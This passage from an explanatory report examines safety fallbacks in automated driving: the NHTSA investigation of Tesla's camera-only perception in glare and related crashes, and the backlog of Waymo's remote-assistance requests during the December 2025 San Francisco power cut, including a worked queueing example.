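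Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This fraction doesn't measure the new detector's coverage, because the nine cases include only crashes and leave out every occasion on which a warning helped the driver, and because "affected" doesn't mean "prevented". Tesla also told investors on a 2025 earnings call that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the loss of performance in glare. When it upgraded the investigation, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

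NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six further incidents.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the information that an engineer would need to calculate the detector's coverage:

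- How long does the system take to recognize poor visibility after it begins, and how long does it then take to warn the driver?
- Which kinds of poor visibility can it not recognize?
- How many miles do Tesla's cars drive each month in each driving mode?

In the letter, NHTSA also requests material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

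The investigation was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, so NHTSA's concerns are preliminary findings. That month, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. If his account is right, the car had no working human fallback.

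In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on federal filings that listed one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems as engaged during the crashes. The authorities had redacted parts of the records, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what failed. A system can also be engaged during a crash without having caused it.

Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal vehicle standards, which is a separate matter from their performance in glare. The cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a detector that only warns the driver would be useless, and the vehicle needs a fallback that can act by itself.

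### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

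Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Some cars blocked emergency crews and buses. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the state regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances".

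The city's emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and in one case staff waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline for reporting blocked streets and the remote assistance meant to clear them failed at the same time because both were overloaded. The county transport agency, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of a later hearing that Waymo had apologized and had blamed the surge in requests for both delays.

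Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, testified that the cars coped well early in the power cut but made more and more requests for help as it continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A backlog builds once requests arrive faster than remote staff can answer them. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute, for example, they can keep up with 15 a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take 15 minutes to reach the front. Cars blocked by the waiting ones may also ask for help, which lengthens the queue further.

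An article published by Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff may have had to move particular cars first. A system that handles each car separately can't easily work out the right order in which to move them.

The cars recognized the dark signals and switched to a more cautious mode as designed. The fallback failed because the whole fleet depended on the same limited staff, so the cars were not independent of each other. Koopman, in an interview with Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. A safety analysis of one car at one junction would probably not have found the problem.

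Waymo paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was much smaller. Fewer requests will shorten the queue in the next power cut, but each request also gave a person the chance to correct the car. The effect on safety at these junctions depends on how often remote staff had told a car to wait when it was about to go, a number that Waymo's account of the power cut doesn't include.
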